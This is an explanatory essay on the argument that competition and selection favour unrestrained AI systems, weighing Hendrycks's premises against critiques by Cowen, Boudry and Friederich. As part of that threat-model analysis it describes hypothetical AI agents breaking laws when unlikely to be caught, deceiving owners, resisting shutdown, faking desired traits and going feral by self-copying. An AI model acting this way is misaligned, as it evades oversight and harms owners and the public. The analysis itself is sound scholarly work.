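# The evolutionary argument that unrestrained AI systems would outcompete restrained ones

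## The claim and the biology it borrows

The evolutionary argument about AI restraint holds that AI systems with few limits will spread faster than systems with many, until they make up most of the systems in use. The argument draws an analogy with nature, where the variant that multiplies fastest tends to take over a population, whether or not anyone wants it to. People who make the argument expect the AI market to work in much the same way. A developer that limits its systems gives up some advantage, its rivals benefit, and the limits disappear along with the developers that kept them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives a detailed version of the argument. Critics answer that people breed AI systems much as they breed dogs, and that breeding produces different results from natural selection.

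Suppose two firms sell the same AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to companies that use it to run their advertising. One firm caps the computing power each copy may use and forbids its agent to break any law or contract. Its rival does neither. The rival's agent can work through more drafts of a campaign, and it can sometimes profit from things the restrained agent may not do, such as harvesting personal data without consent, so its campaigns sell a little more. Customers who compare results switch to the rival, which spends the extra revenue on a better model, and other developers copy its design. After enough rounds of this, restrained agents become rare, although nobody set out to get rid of them.

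The part of the story about rules rests on a small piece of mathematics. An agent without a rule has every option open to an agent with the rule, plus some others. Let *S* be the set of actions that the rule permits, *U* the larger set without it, and *v(a)* the payoff from action *a*. Then

$$\max_{a \in S} v(a) \le \max_{a \in U} v(a)$$

so an agent that chooses well can't do worse for having the extra options. Hendrycks makes the same point with two instructions: an agent under orders not to get caught breaking the law will generally outperform one under orders never to break it, even if it seldom uses the freedom. But the inequality holds only while *v* stays fixed. If customers, courts or insurers treat a firm differently because its agent lacks the rule, the payoffs themselves change, and the extra options may cost more than they bring in.

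### What counts as a restraint

A restraint is a limit that someone places on an AI system's computing power, copying, autonomy, or actions, or on how quickly new versions come out. A system is unrestrained when it has fewer or weaker limits than its rivals, so the same system could count as unrestrained in one market and restrained in another.

A cap on computing power or on the number of copies limits resources. A cap on computing power puts a system at a disadvantage on every task where more computation would have helped, and a tighter cap increases the disadvantage. A cap on copies is different because it directly slows the system's spread, however good the system is.

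The disadvantage from limits on behaviour varies more from case to case. A ban on deceiving customers doesn't hold an agent back when deception would not have helped it. A requirement to ask a person before spending money delays the agent briefly each time, and the delay matters more as the agent gets faster relative to the person.

Limits on pace delay a system's training or release. The finished system may be just as capable as it would have been without the delay, but the developer loses time in the lead and the customers who meanwhile sign up elsewhere.

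Some kinds of restraint are a much bigger competitive disadvantage than others, so evidence about one kind is of little use in judging the others. The example of the law-abiding agent is about restraints on behaviour, so even if it is convincing, it gives no reason to think that a cap on computing power or a two-month delay would ruin a developer.

### Natural selection, blind and directed

The usual statement of what natural selection requires comes from *The Units of Selection*, by the geneticist Lewontin (1970). Individuals in a population must differ (variation), those differences must go with different rates of survival and reproduction (differences in fitness), and offspring must tend to resemble their parents in fitness (inheritance). While all three conditions hold, the population will evolve.

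The conditions don't mention genes. Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would work as well as biological inheritance, and that the individuals could be molecules, organisms or whole species. This generality lets people apply the theory to software, and critics of the AI argument mostly don't dispute it. One critic, the philosopher Maarten Boudry, grants in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection works just as well in silicon as in carbon. But the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith reads Lewontin's later wording in *Evolution and Natural Selection* as a conditional: if the conditions hold for a trait, we should expect the trait to evolve. Biology can't settle whether they hold for limits on AI systems, which is a question of fact.

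Fitness in this theory is the rate at which a variant spreads compared with other variants. It does not measure merit, and it depends on strength only sometimes. An AI system can spread by being copied, sold or imitated, so Hendrycks uses the word to mean how much a system spreads.

Fitness differences can change a population's makeup even when resources aren't scarce. Lewontin's example is a pair of bacterial strains growing in more broth than they can use. Suppose the strains start in equal numbers, and one divides every 20 minutes and the other every 25. After ten hours, the faster strain has doubled 30 times and the slower one 24 times, so the faster strain outnumbers the slower by 2⁶, or 64, to one. The slower strain has still grown about 17 million-fold. A booming AI market could look like this for a while, with restrained systems losing share every year even as their sales grow.

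A variant's fitness also depends on its environment. Lewontin described test-tube experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues used an enzyme to replicate strands of RNA. When the mixture contained a substance that inhibits copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original strand every 4.1. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage. The inhibitor was a selection pressure, a feature of the environment that makes variants with some trait spread faster than variants without it. The claim that unrestrained AI systems are fitter is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which customers are buying and under which laws.

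Even where Lewontin's conditions hold, one variant need not take over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes populations that meet the conditions but remain a stable mixture. This can happen when each of two types spreads while it is the rarer one, so that the advantages cancel out at equal numbers and both types remain. Restrained agents might persist in this way if buyers valued them more as they became rarer.

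Darwin explained natural selection by comparing it with the work of breeders, who choose which pigeons, dogs and cattle will reproduce. But the two processes differ in a way that is important for AI. Breeding is directed selection, in which people or other agents with foresight choose which variants to copy. Natural selection is blind, because no agent chooses what survives, as when a drought kills the plants with shallow roots. Both processes can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but they may favour opposite traits. Boudry, in an essay for Human Progress, argues that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. Most dog breeds are friendly because breeders selected hard against aggression.

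Blind and directed selection differ by degree. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as intelligent agents steer it more. It isn't obvious where the AI market falls on that scale, because buyers choose individual systems with some foresight but nobody chooses the overall mix that results.

### Competition, niches and trade-offs

The bacteria in the broth outgrew their neighbours without harming them. For one population to drive another out, the two must draw on something limited. In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, the ecologist Hardin (1960) stated the rule as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." It applies to two populations that don't interbreed, live in the same territory and occupy the same niche, meaning they make their living in the same way. If one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually be the only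 one left.

Hardin illustrates the principle with an imaginary bank that has two depositors. One earns 2 per cent compound interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes away one million, in proportion to what each holds. The second depositor eventually has everything, but at those rates the ratio between the two accounts takes about 7,000 years to double. The principle predicts which competitor will win but not how long it will take, and for a technology that changes every few months, the timing may matter more than the winner.

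The experiments that ecologists usually cite for the principle date from the 1930s. In *The Struggle for Existence*, the Russian biologist Gause described putting twenty *Paramecium aurelia* and twenty *Paramecium caudatum*, two single-celled species, into small tubes of salt solution with a fixed dose of bacteria as food. Every day for 25 days, he renewed the solution and the bacteria, and took out a tenth of the liquid to count the paramecia in it. Both species grew for about eight days. By then they were eating all the available food, and *P. caudatum* then dwindled as *P. aurelia* displaced it.

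The daily count was part of the mechanism. Gause destroyed each sample, which removed a tenth of each population every day and left a little food unused. The faster breeder replaced its own losses and took some of the room its competitor had left. In a cleaner version of the experiment, *P. aurelia* had a growth coefficient of 1.12 against 0.79 for *P. caudatum*, and under these conditions the contest always ended with a single species. A saturated market has a similar turnover, because even when every company has an agent, developers still compete for the contracts that come up for renewal.

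*P. caudatum* did coexist with a third species, *P. bursaria*. According to Macmillan's textbook figure *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, *P. caudatum* fed mainly on floating bacteria and *P. bursaria* mainly on yeast, so they had different niches. Gause noted that the tubes with bacteria alone offered a single niche, whereas nature offers a great many, and that a species beaten in one may win in another. Similarly, a hospital that can only buy agents its regulator accepts and a fraudster who wants an agent willing to lie create different niches for AI agents. Hardin observed that businesses escape exclusion in the same way, by selling a slightly different product, and also by forming cartels or getting laws passed that restrain competition.

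Hardin's condition that the populations do not interbreed doesn't hold for AI developers. Companies borrow ideas from competitors, as Boudry and Friederich observe, so the firm with the capped agent can copy whatever else made its rival's agent better and keep the cap.

Hardin thought that observation alone could not refute the principle. When two similar species live side by side for years, a believer concludes that their niches must differ somewhere and looks for the difference. A defender of the AI argument could likewise explain the survival of every restrained system by saying it has its own niche. To avoid that, the defender would have to say beforehand which systems compete for which customers.

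The theory is also less general than Hardin's four words suggest. Many plankton species coexist in the open sea on a handful of resources, which has puzzled ecologists for decades. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, built a mathematical model in which any number of species can coexist on four resources. They showed that earlier attempts to prove exclusion all relied on a very restrictive assumption, that growth rates are linear functions of the resources. Even when exclusion occurs, the winner can be hard to predict. Hardin reports that the biologist Thomas Park spent more than a decade keeping two species of flour beetle together. One species always died out, but not always the same one, even when Park's group held the conditions as constant as they could.

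The result in Gause's tubes also depended on the food. The bacterium that served as food gave off waste that held *P. caudatum* back. In later work with two colleagues, Gause found that without this bacterium *P. caudatum* bred faster, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste in the water better. Which species wins then depends on whether speed or tolerance matters more. This is a trade-off, in which an organism that is very good at one thing is usually worse at another. Biologists call an imaginary organism that escapes all trade-offs a "Darwinian demon". It would breed from the moment of its birth, have endless offspring and never die. No such organism exists, because energy that goes into offspring can't also go into staying alive.

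Unlike a Darwinian demon, an AI system without restraints still faces trade-offs. A developer who lifts a cap on computing power has to pay for the extra computing. An agent willing to lie for its owner may also be willing to lie to its owner. The evolutionary argument holds only if removing a limit increases fitness after subtracting costs like these, and there is no general biological reason why it should.

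### Systems and developers

The evolving population could be AI systems or their developers. AI systems form lineages, in which one system descends from another by copying, retraining or redesign. Developers differ in their policies, grow or shrink at different rates, and keep their policies from year to year or adopt them from each other. People who say that restraint "loses" often don't specify which population they mean.

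Lewontin showed that selection can act at more than one level at once, and in opposite directions. In the "red" mutant of the fungus *Aspergillus*, an abnormal particle inside the cell suppresses replication of the normal one, so selection among particles favours the abnormal one. But a fungus with only abnormal particles dies, so selection among whole organisms favours the normal particle. These opposing pressures maintain a mixture of both. An AI agent that breaks rules could be in the abnormal particle's position. It might win every internal comparison and replace the firm's more careful agents, then cause a lawsuit that bankrupts the firm.

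Conversely, a restrained developer can fail while the restrained lineage flourishes. For example, a developer might delay each release for safety tests, run out of money and close. A competitor might then hire its engineers and adopt its cautious design, which customers like.

Lewontin also warned in 1970 that biologists had plenty of theory about selection on units other than the individual organism, but almost no direct evidence for it. Such theory is especially hard to apply to AI developers because so few of them build the most capable systems. In a group that small, one lawsuit or one quarrel among founders can outweigh a steady advantage.

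The population of systems may also change without any competition between developers. A company might sell capped and uncapped versions of its agent, notice that the uncapped one earns more, and withdraw the other. Or it might decide that an old limit is no longer worth the trouble. Both are examples of loosening, a developer's own decision to weaken a restraint. Loosening can remove all restrained systems from the market even if no restrained developer loses ground to a rival.

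## The argument, premise by premise

### Where the idea came from

In June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* came out, the writer Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines in a letter to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. The letter was called *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". Butler traced every machine back to the lever, as if machines were animals with a common ancestor, and thought watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. In Butler's view, "subservience to the use of man" had played the role among machines that natural selection plays among plants and animals, because people chose which machines to copy. Butler still thought the machines would end up in charge, because people kept giving them more power and more people spent their lives tending them. The letter predicts that machines will treat people kindly, since they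 will need people to build and repair them, but it ends by calling for the destruction of every machine.

The part of the argument about competition between the builders of machines comes from economists, not from Butler. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that a market selects firms by the profits they actually make, whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. After a while the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might think their drivers had planned well. If the stations move to another road, different travellers get through, although nobody has changed course. Petrol stands for profit: firms that make losses disappear, and other firms copy whatever the survivors seem to have in common, so imitation plays the role of heredity.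 People who make the AI argument likewise reason that unrestrained systems can spread even if no developer wants them to.

But under this theory, a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the largest possible one, so a developer that covers its costs can stay in business with its limits in place. A firm can make a profit by being better than its actual competitors, which means that a limit all of them share doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

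Alchian also warned against reading too much into success. He borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing. Many companies have tried to build AI agents, so some of the few market leaders may have been lucky, and their policies on restraint may have had little to do with their success.

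In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter turned this outlook into formal models in which a firm's routines function like genes. A developer's habit of testing each AI model for two months before release would be one such routine.

Farmer and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, applied the idea to machines again. They expected organisms of human design, able to reproduce and evolve, to appear within 50 to 100 years, and they thought economic incentives made this unavoidable. At first, people would edit the organisms' "genomes" for commercial purposes, much as engineers revise the blueprints of a car. Later, the organisms might edit their own. Farmer and Belin worried most about self-reproducing war machines, which people might be unable to dismantle once they were in place, even if everyone agreed to try. They argued that people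 had to act early because they could shape the organisms' drives only at the start.

### Agents with bespoke goals

Butler, Farmer and Belin wrote about machines gaining on people. Hendrycks adds the claim that the machines with the weakest limits will gain the most.

The story begins with companies using AI agents for ordinary business. They give each agent a goal, such as designing the next car or fixing the bugs in an operating system, and side-constraints, which are rules it must keep while pursuing that goal, such as "Don't lie." Each company tailors the goals and rules to its own needs, so the agents become varied, and less responsible companies write weaker rules. People check the agents' work carefully at first, but after months without having to correct anything, they stop checking to save money and start giving vaguer orders. An agent that has written good advertisements for a year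 is now free to plan whole campaigns, with a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that hold back lose to those that don't. Eventually the agents design their own successors, and people have less and less influence over the next generation.

In Hendrycks's central example, an agent told not to get caught breaking the law outperforms one told never to break it. In a more calculating version, the first agent may risk getting caught as long as the fines do not exceed the profits. Hendrycks expects companies to adopt whichever agents do better.

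The formal argument's first premise is that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that increases an agent's own spread at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. The second is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures people would otherwise apply. Together, the two premises imply that the most influential future agents will probably be selfish. Hendrycks concludes that even if some careful developers succeed in building altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. If that is right, a developer could solve every technical problem with its own systems and the world could still end up with dangerous ones.

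Selfishness is different from lack of restraint. An agent could be selfish under a strict cap on computing power, or behave well with no limits. The claim about restraint is narrower than Hendrycks's whole thesis and could be true even if evolution did not favour selfish AI.

Hendrycks cites the history of game-playing programs as evidence that competition has already reduced safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and soon played well enough to beat Deep Blue easily, but its reasoning was much harder to follow. Developers switched to systems like AlphaZero, giving up transparency for performance. This is some evidence that people who choose AI systems won't give up much performance to keep a safety property. It is weaker evidence about restraint,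 because Deep Blue's transparency was a byproduct of its method rather than a limit someone had imposed.

### The premises and what happens without them

The argument about restraint can be stated as four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems and their developers vary in how restrained they are, pass their traits on, and spread at different rates.
2. Restraint slows spread.
3. Selectors, meaning whoever or whatever decides which systems spread, do not reward restraint enough to repay its cost.
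4. Unrestrained rivals exist, and nobody can hold them to the same limits.

Conclusion: unrestrained systems gain share, and restrained developers shrink relative to their rivals or loosen their limits.

Competition can produce a lasting trend only if traits carry over. If a lottery reset every developer's limits each January, developers with strict limits would lose customers during the year, but the next draw might give them the loosest limits in the industry, and the losses would never add up to a trend. Real developers do carry their designs forward. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse architectures and datasets that worked before. Hendrycks compares them to browser makers. Chrome spread because users liked it, and Microsoft eventually built its own browser on the same underlying technology.

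The premise about variation and inheritance is therefore easy to satisfy, but by itself it shows only that selection happens, not how strong it is. In lecture slides on the same argument, Hendrycks says that the strength of selection depends on how much competition and variation there is, and he expects both to be high. Boudry and Friederich question whether selection by developers and customers is the kind that breeds selfishness.

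If engineers found a way to make agents honest without making them slower or less useful, restraint would not put them at a competitive disadvantage. Honest agents would then spread as fast as the others, even if customers paid nothing extra for honesty and some rivals did not bother with it. Their share could drift up or down by chance, but it would have no tendency to fall.

Hendrycks gives two reasons to expect restraint to put an AI system at a disadvantage. A restrained system has fewer options, and it may also be easier to get rid of. If one system is simple to switch off and another is embedded in a company's daily operations, people will switch off the first more often. An off-switch could then be a handicap even for a system that does its job as well as its rivals.

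A costly limit can still survive if someone pays for it. Imagine a hospital whose insurer charges less when its agents ask a doctor before changing a prescription. Faster agents that never ask are on sale, but the saving on insurance is worth more than the lost time, so hospitals buy the cautious ones. Let *c* be the annual growth that a limit costs its developer directly, and *b* the extra growth that selectors give the developer because of the limit. The restrained developer loses ground only if

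$$b < c$$

The premise about rewards matters only if the premise about costs is true, because a limit that costs nothing needs no reward. Separating the two is still useful because engineers can lower *c*, while *b* is mostly up to customers, insurers and governments.

The browser example is some evidence against the claim that selectors don't reward safety. Internet Explorer benefited from Microsoft's monopoly, and Microsoft prevented users from removing it. Users still left, partly, as Hendrycks says, because of its reputation for poor security. But the users themselves were at risk, and they would have had less reason to switch if the browser had endangered only strangers.

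Finally, suppose that every developer must obey the same cap on computing power and inspectors can enforce it. The cap slows everyone down and no customer pays extra for it, but nobody can win customers by exceeding it. A developer that set itself a tighter cap would still lose ground, so restraint would fall to the legal minimum but no further.

Hendrycks describes another scenario in which AI systems face no unrestrained rivals. A fictional lab called OpenMind discovers a simple recipe for human-level AI and sells the result at a reasonable price, so others have little incentive to develop their own. OpenMind's well-meaning researchers then determine the character of most of the world's advanced AI. Hendrycks calls this scenario highly improbable and expects there to be many developers with different aims.

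The hardest case is war, where Hendrycks imagines military leaders whose enemy is handing decisions to AI. If they do the same, they face a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their systems, but if they refuse, they are certain to lose the war. Leaders who see defeat as the end of their country may accept that risk, even though both sides might prefer that neither had to. They would be giving up restraint because they can't impose it on the enemy, so Hendrycks's remedies include institutions as well as better training.

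### Shrinking and loosening

The conclusion covers two ways for restraint to decline. Restrained developers can lose share, or they can change their policies. The Price equation, which Hendrycks calls the central equation for the evolution of traits, separates the two. Let *z* be the strictness of a developer's limits, *w* the factor by which its sales grow in a year, and a bar over a letter an average across the market, weighted by each developer's share at the start of the year. Then the change in average strictness is

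$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The covariance term measures the effect of lost share, and it is negative when stricter developers grow more slowly. The other term measures the effect of developers changing their own limits.

Suppose two developers each have half the market. One scores 8 out of 10 for strictness and grows by 10 per cent in a year, while the other scores 2 and grows by 30 per cent. If neither changes its policy, the average strictness of the systems sold falls from 5 to 4.75. If the strict developer also relaxes its limits from 8 to 6, the average falls to about 3.83. Relaxing the limits lowers the average by more than three times as much as the strict developer's loss of market share does. The strict developer is still growing, so it could keep its limits and stay in business with a smaller share.

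The equation describes one year at a time, and the decline continues only while the premises remain true. It would stop, for example, if restrained agents became more valuable as they became rarer, raising *b* until it equalled *c*.

### When an extra option helps

The claim that limits on behaviour slow an AI system's spread depends mainly on the idea that more options can't hurt an agent that chooses well. But real agents make mistakes, and some options are more dangerous to misjudge than others.

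Suppose an agent meets 100 chances a year to break a rule, each worth $10,000 to its owner, and the fine for getting caught is $200,000. Breaking the rule pays if the chance of getting caught is below 5 per cent. The agent estimates the chance at 2 per cent, so it expects to gain $6,000 each time and takes every opportunity. If the true chance is 8 per cent, it loses $6,000 each time on average, or $600,000 over the year, while an agent that never breaks the rule loses nothing.

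Mistakes like this are likely because an agent that searches many possible actions for the most profitable one will tend to choose actions whose risks it has underestimated. A prohibition protects the owner from some of these errors. That protection becomes less valuable as agents get better at judging risk, so Hendrycks's example may grow stronger on this point over time.

Whether an unrestrained agent has a competitive advantage depends on who its actions harm, as well as on its judgement. If an agent harvests personal data without consent and the authorities rarely notice, its buyer keeps the profit while strangers bear the harm, so the buyer has a reason to choose that agent. But if an agent hides its mistakes from its buyer, the buyer bears the harm, and the freedom to deceive makes the agent worth less to them. We should therefore expect competition to weaken limits that protect strangers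 sooner than limits that protect buyers.

The advantage may also be small, because the agent may rarely use its freedom. If using it helps in one job out of 200 and adds 20 per cent to that job's value, the average gain is 0.1 per cent. Ordinary differences in quality between two models could easily outweigh that.

### How the argument differs from instrumental convergence

People who worry about AI often make another, similar-sounding argument called instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to seek power. An agent whose only goal is to fix bugs will fix more of them if it has more computers and nobody switches it off. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) credit Omohundro (2008) with an argument of this kind, that goal-directed systems have incentives to preserve themselves and acquire resources.

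Instrumental convergence doesn't depend on selection, so it could apply to a single system with no rivals or copies. The evolutionary argument requires a population of systems that spread at different rates, but those systems don't need to have goals. A program could become common just because it is inconvenient to remove. Hendrycks calls the evolutionary version "fitness convergence", meaning that different systems end up with similar traits because those traits help them spread.

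The two ideas can make opposite predictions. An agent that hoards resources may spread more slowly than one that spends them on making other agents, and an agent that sacrifices itself for close copies may help its lineage. Hendrycks applies this to the thought experiment about a powerful AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. In the usual version, the AI tries to take over the world. Hendrycks thinks it would not be very fit in an environment where other AIs did not share this single goal.

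Instrumental convergence would be less plausible if capable agents with many different goals readily accepted shutdown, whereas the evolutionary argument would be less plausible if heavily restrained systems kept their market share for years against less restrained rivals.

Hendrycks uses both natural selection and instrumental convergence. In the story about bespoke goals, for instance, many agents develop self-preservation because they must keep functioning to achieve their goals. Selection can spread only traits that some systems already have, and goal-directed reasoning is one possible source of those traits. The argument about restraint doesn't depend on instrumental convergence, because companies can create less restrained agents themselves by writing weaker instructions.

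### Cowen's request for a model

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen responded to Hendrycks on the blog Marginal Revolution, in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* Cowen noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and could not see how verbal arguments supported such an extreme conclusion. He asked why not build a formal model for AI, since evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. He also complained that the paper's discussion of incentives relied on odd anecdotes, such as one about a Paris dog that pushed children into the Seine to earn steaks for rescuing them.

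Cowen wanted any model to account for how people spread the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Users already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Some customers might want ruthless agents, but Cowen doubted that most people look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant, and thought this preference would vary with the job.

This is a good objection to the premise about rewards, since an account in which agents win by cheating leaves out the customers who would rather not use agents that cheat. But Hendrycks points out that an AI can also spread by only appearing useful, for instance by telling users what they want to hear.

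Cowen also asked for principal-agent contracts, which economists study as ways for one party (the principal) to get good work from another (the agent) whose effort is hard to observe. If the agent pays the principal a fixed fee and keeps whatever its work earns beyond that, it bears the full consequences of slacking. If it also doesn't mind risk, the result can be as good as if the principal could observe all of its effort. An agent that dislikes risk needs a safer deal, so it will slack somewhat, though Marginal Revolution's post argues that it may still do a fair amount of work. If AIs did no work, people might stop investing in them.

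Contracts like these would help stop agents from cheating their owners, provided the agents care about the payment. They would do much less to enforce limits that protect everyone else, since a company that wants a competitor's trade secrets could use a perfect contract to get its agent to steal them more efficiently.

It was still fair to ask for a model. Whether restrained systems lose ground depends on whether *b* is smaller than *c*, and invented examples can't show that, because the hospital with the cheaper insurance is as easy to imagine as the company with the lawbreaking agent. Researchers have since built such models. In one, Lo and Zhao find that selection can favour AI systems that help people if those systems depend on human support and people give it to the ones that help.

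## Whether AI systems evolve by natural selection

The argument's first premise is that AI systems and their developers meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection: they differ in restraint, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. Few people deny that AI systems in general meet these conditions. People disagree about how much follows, because the conditions cover deliberate breeding, as with spaniels, as well as selection by the environment, as in a drought. They also disagree about what changes once AI systems start to design each other.

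### How AI meets Lewontin's conditions

Hendrycks argues that AI systems will vary because there will be many of them. He thinks agents will spread gradually, getting better at one task after another. He considers this more likely than the scenario some people who worry about AI imagine, in which a single system becomes nearly omnipotent almost overnight, before anyone has built a second. Users will tailor agents to different jobs, and developers will have a further reason to keep several systems because they tend to be more accurate together than any one of them is alone. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks writes in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* that every new model adds variation, however little it resembles the others.

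Hendrycks calls the second condition "retention" instead of "inheritance" because it requires only that later versions resemble earlier ones. Ideas can meet this condition without chromosomes or exact copying. Chemistry, for example, descends from alchemy because each generation of scholars learned from the last. The Price equation likewise has no term for copying or reproduction. An AI system can therefore inherit traits when a developer customises an older model, when one system imitates another's behaviour, or when one system produces the data that trains the next. Evolution can also happen quickly under this condition, since a hundred versions in a year can add up to a very different system even if each version resembles the one just before it.

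AI systems also differ in fitness, since people copy and imitate some of them more than others. bturtel's *Darwin's LLMs* takes its evidence from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Downloads there range from none to millions per model, and developers choose between models by size, speed and test scores. Many models are modified copies of others, and bturtel notes that a copy keeps most of its parent's traits unless further training overwrites them.

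That exception matters for restraint. A developer may train a model to refuse certain requests and then publish it, and anyone who downloads it can train away the refusals and keep the rest. A cap on computing power may be only a setting on the developer's servers, in which case a copy running elsewhere would not have it. So evidence that models inherit their abilities is only weak evidence that they inherit their limits. Limits persist mostly because developers keep the same policies from one model to the next, so the premise is better supported for developers than for models.

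### How Darwinian the process is

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but consider them easy to satisfy. They use a framework from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, which places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension measures one way a population can resemble a textbook case of natural selection. The dimensions include how faithfully traits pass from parent to offspring, how much success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck, and whether small changes in design affect fitness slightly or sharply.

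Some populations meet the conditions only marginally. Empires grow at different rates, but it is hard to say when one has reproduced. Most computer viruses copy themselves very well but never mutate, so there is little variation to select from.

AI development also differs from the textbook case of natural selection. In living things, variation begins with rare errors in copying DNA. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks leaves unclear whether variation in AI comes mainly from copying errors, deliberate trials by designers, or changes too large to compare usefully with mutation.

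AI systems also differ from animals in how they inherit traits. An animal gets its genes almost entirely from its parents, so lines of descent form a tree whose branches stay separate. AI developers take ideas from competitors, which is easier when those competitors publish their models. This mixes the lines of descent, which Boudry and Friederich think weakens natural selection. If one firm's agent wins customers because it has a better memory, but every rival adds the same kind of memory within a month, the firm loses its advantage before market shares have moved very far.

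But the better memory has still spread through the market. Borrowing weakens selection among complete systems but lets individual features spread faster, much as genes that pass between bacteria can spread through many strains at once. Developers could copy a weaker rule about personal data as readily as a better memory, and they could also copy a safety technique that is easy to adopt. If weaker rules spread this way, many restrained developers might survive but give up their restraint.

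Engineers can also redesign a system all at once, whereas natural selection mostly works through small modifications of what already exists. Engineers who partly understand their materials can predict what a big change will do. Aircraft designers, for instance, combined trial and error with the laws of aerodynamics. An AI developer can discard an architecture that took years to refine, along with any advantage its lineage had built up.

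Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to how much intelligent agents direct the process. People can influence which variants arise and decide which ones to keep. The second power is greater, because a breeder who kept only the tamest animals would end up with tame animals even if the variants were random.

Boudry and Friederich's main objection is that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. In an appendix, he sets aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection because, he says, it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that Lewontin's conditions cover both, and that AI development meets this broad definition. But they argue that his prediction of selfish AI depends on a narrower one, because only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. His examples of selfishness come from the wild, where lions kill the cubs of rival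 males and cuckoos leave their eggs in other birds' nests.

The charge is fair about selfishness, though Hendrycks's premise that competition weakens safety measures offers a way to connect the two meanings. That premise is a prediction about how people will choose under pressure, and it doesn't follow from Lewontin's conditions.

### Dogs, cats and feral machines

Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dogs meet that test, but house cats barely do, since most roam and choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that friendly dogs show Lewontin's conditions can hold without producing selfishness. Aggression varied among dogs and puppies inherited it, but people often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

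They think AI systems are domesticated in the same sense. People decided what to build, discard and sell between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 did not emerge from competition among slightly altered copies of GPT-4. Even when engineers use evolutionary methods within a project, people decide when to start and stop. Developers will probably also weed out systems that look deceitful or power-seeking, so those traits should ordinarily reduce a system's fitness.

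One could still describe domestication from the replicator's side and say that a cocker spaniel's genes trick breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich think this isn't strictly wrong but adds nothing when a breeder wanted floppy ears. They prefer to reserve talk of selfish replicators for cases in which nobody is choosing.

Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, however. Some breeders deliberately produced fighting dogs, and an army could likewise select AI systems for lethality while keeping complete control over which ones it copied. Breeders also make mistakes. For most of history they didn't know how inheritance worked, and potato breeders sometimes ended up with poisonous plants because a dormant gene had become active again. Boudry and Friederich expect AI to become similarly opaque to its makers, which would make engineers rely more on trial and error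 again, though selection still wouldn't be blind.

Boudry and Friederich argue that, although a clever AI system might work out what traits its selectors want and pretend to have them, this deception can't explain where its selfishness came from. A system that deceives people in order to survive must already want to survive. For the process to count as Darwinian, each generation would have to be a little more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect this. They also don't think competition between companies is enough to make selection blind, and they point to aviation and nuclear energy as industries that became safer under competition.

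Boudry and Friederich's reassurance applies only while AI systems remain domesticated. An animal population goes feral when it escapes and regains control of its own reproduction. AI systems would go feral if they copied themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and competed for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be dangerous. After many generations, the surviving systems would probably resist being switched off. Such systems might escape human control through human error, or because somebody deliberately made them compete with each other.

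Selection against restraint would be especially strong among feral AI systems, which copy themselves outside human control. A developer can keep a restrained system on the market for reasons other than how widely it spreads, but in a feral population a system's success depends only on how many copies it makes.

Feral animals can keep some of the traits people bred into their ancestors, at least at first. A reader commenting on one of Boudry's essays observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because they descend from animals that people shaped. Feral AI systems would likewise start with the traits their developers had selected, and whether they still had those traits later would depend on how many generations had passed.

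### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels defined "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. In their abstract, which The Living Library reprinted as *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. These scenarios correspond closely to Boudry and Friederich's categories of domesticated and feral.

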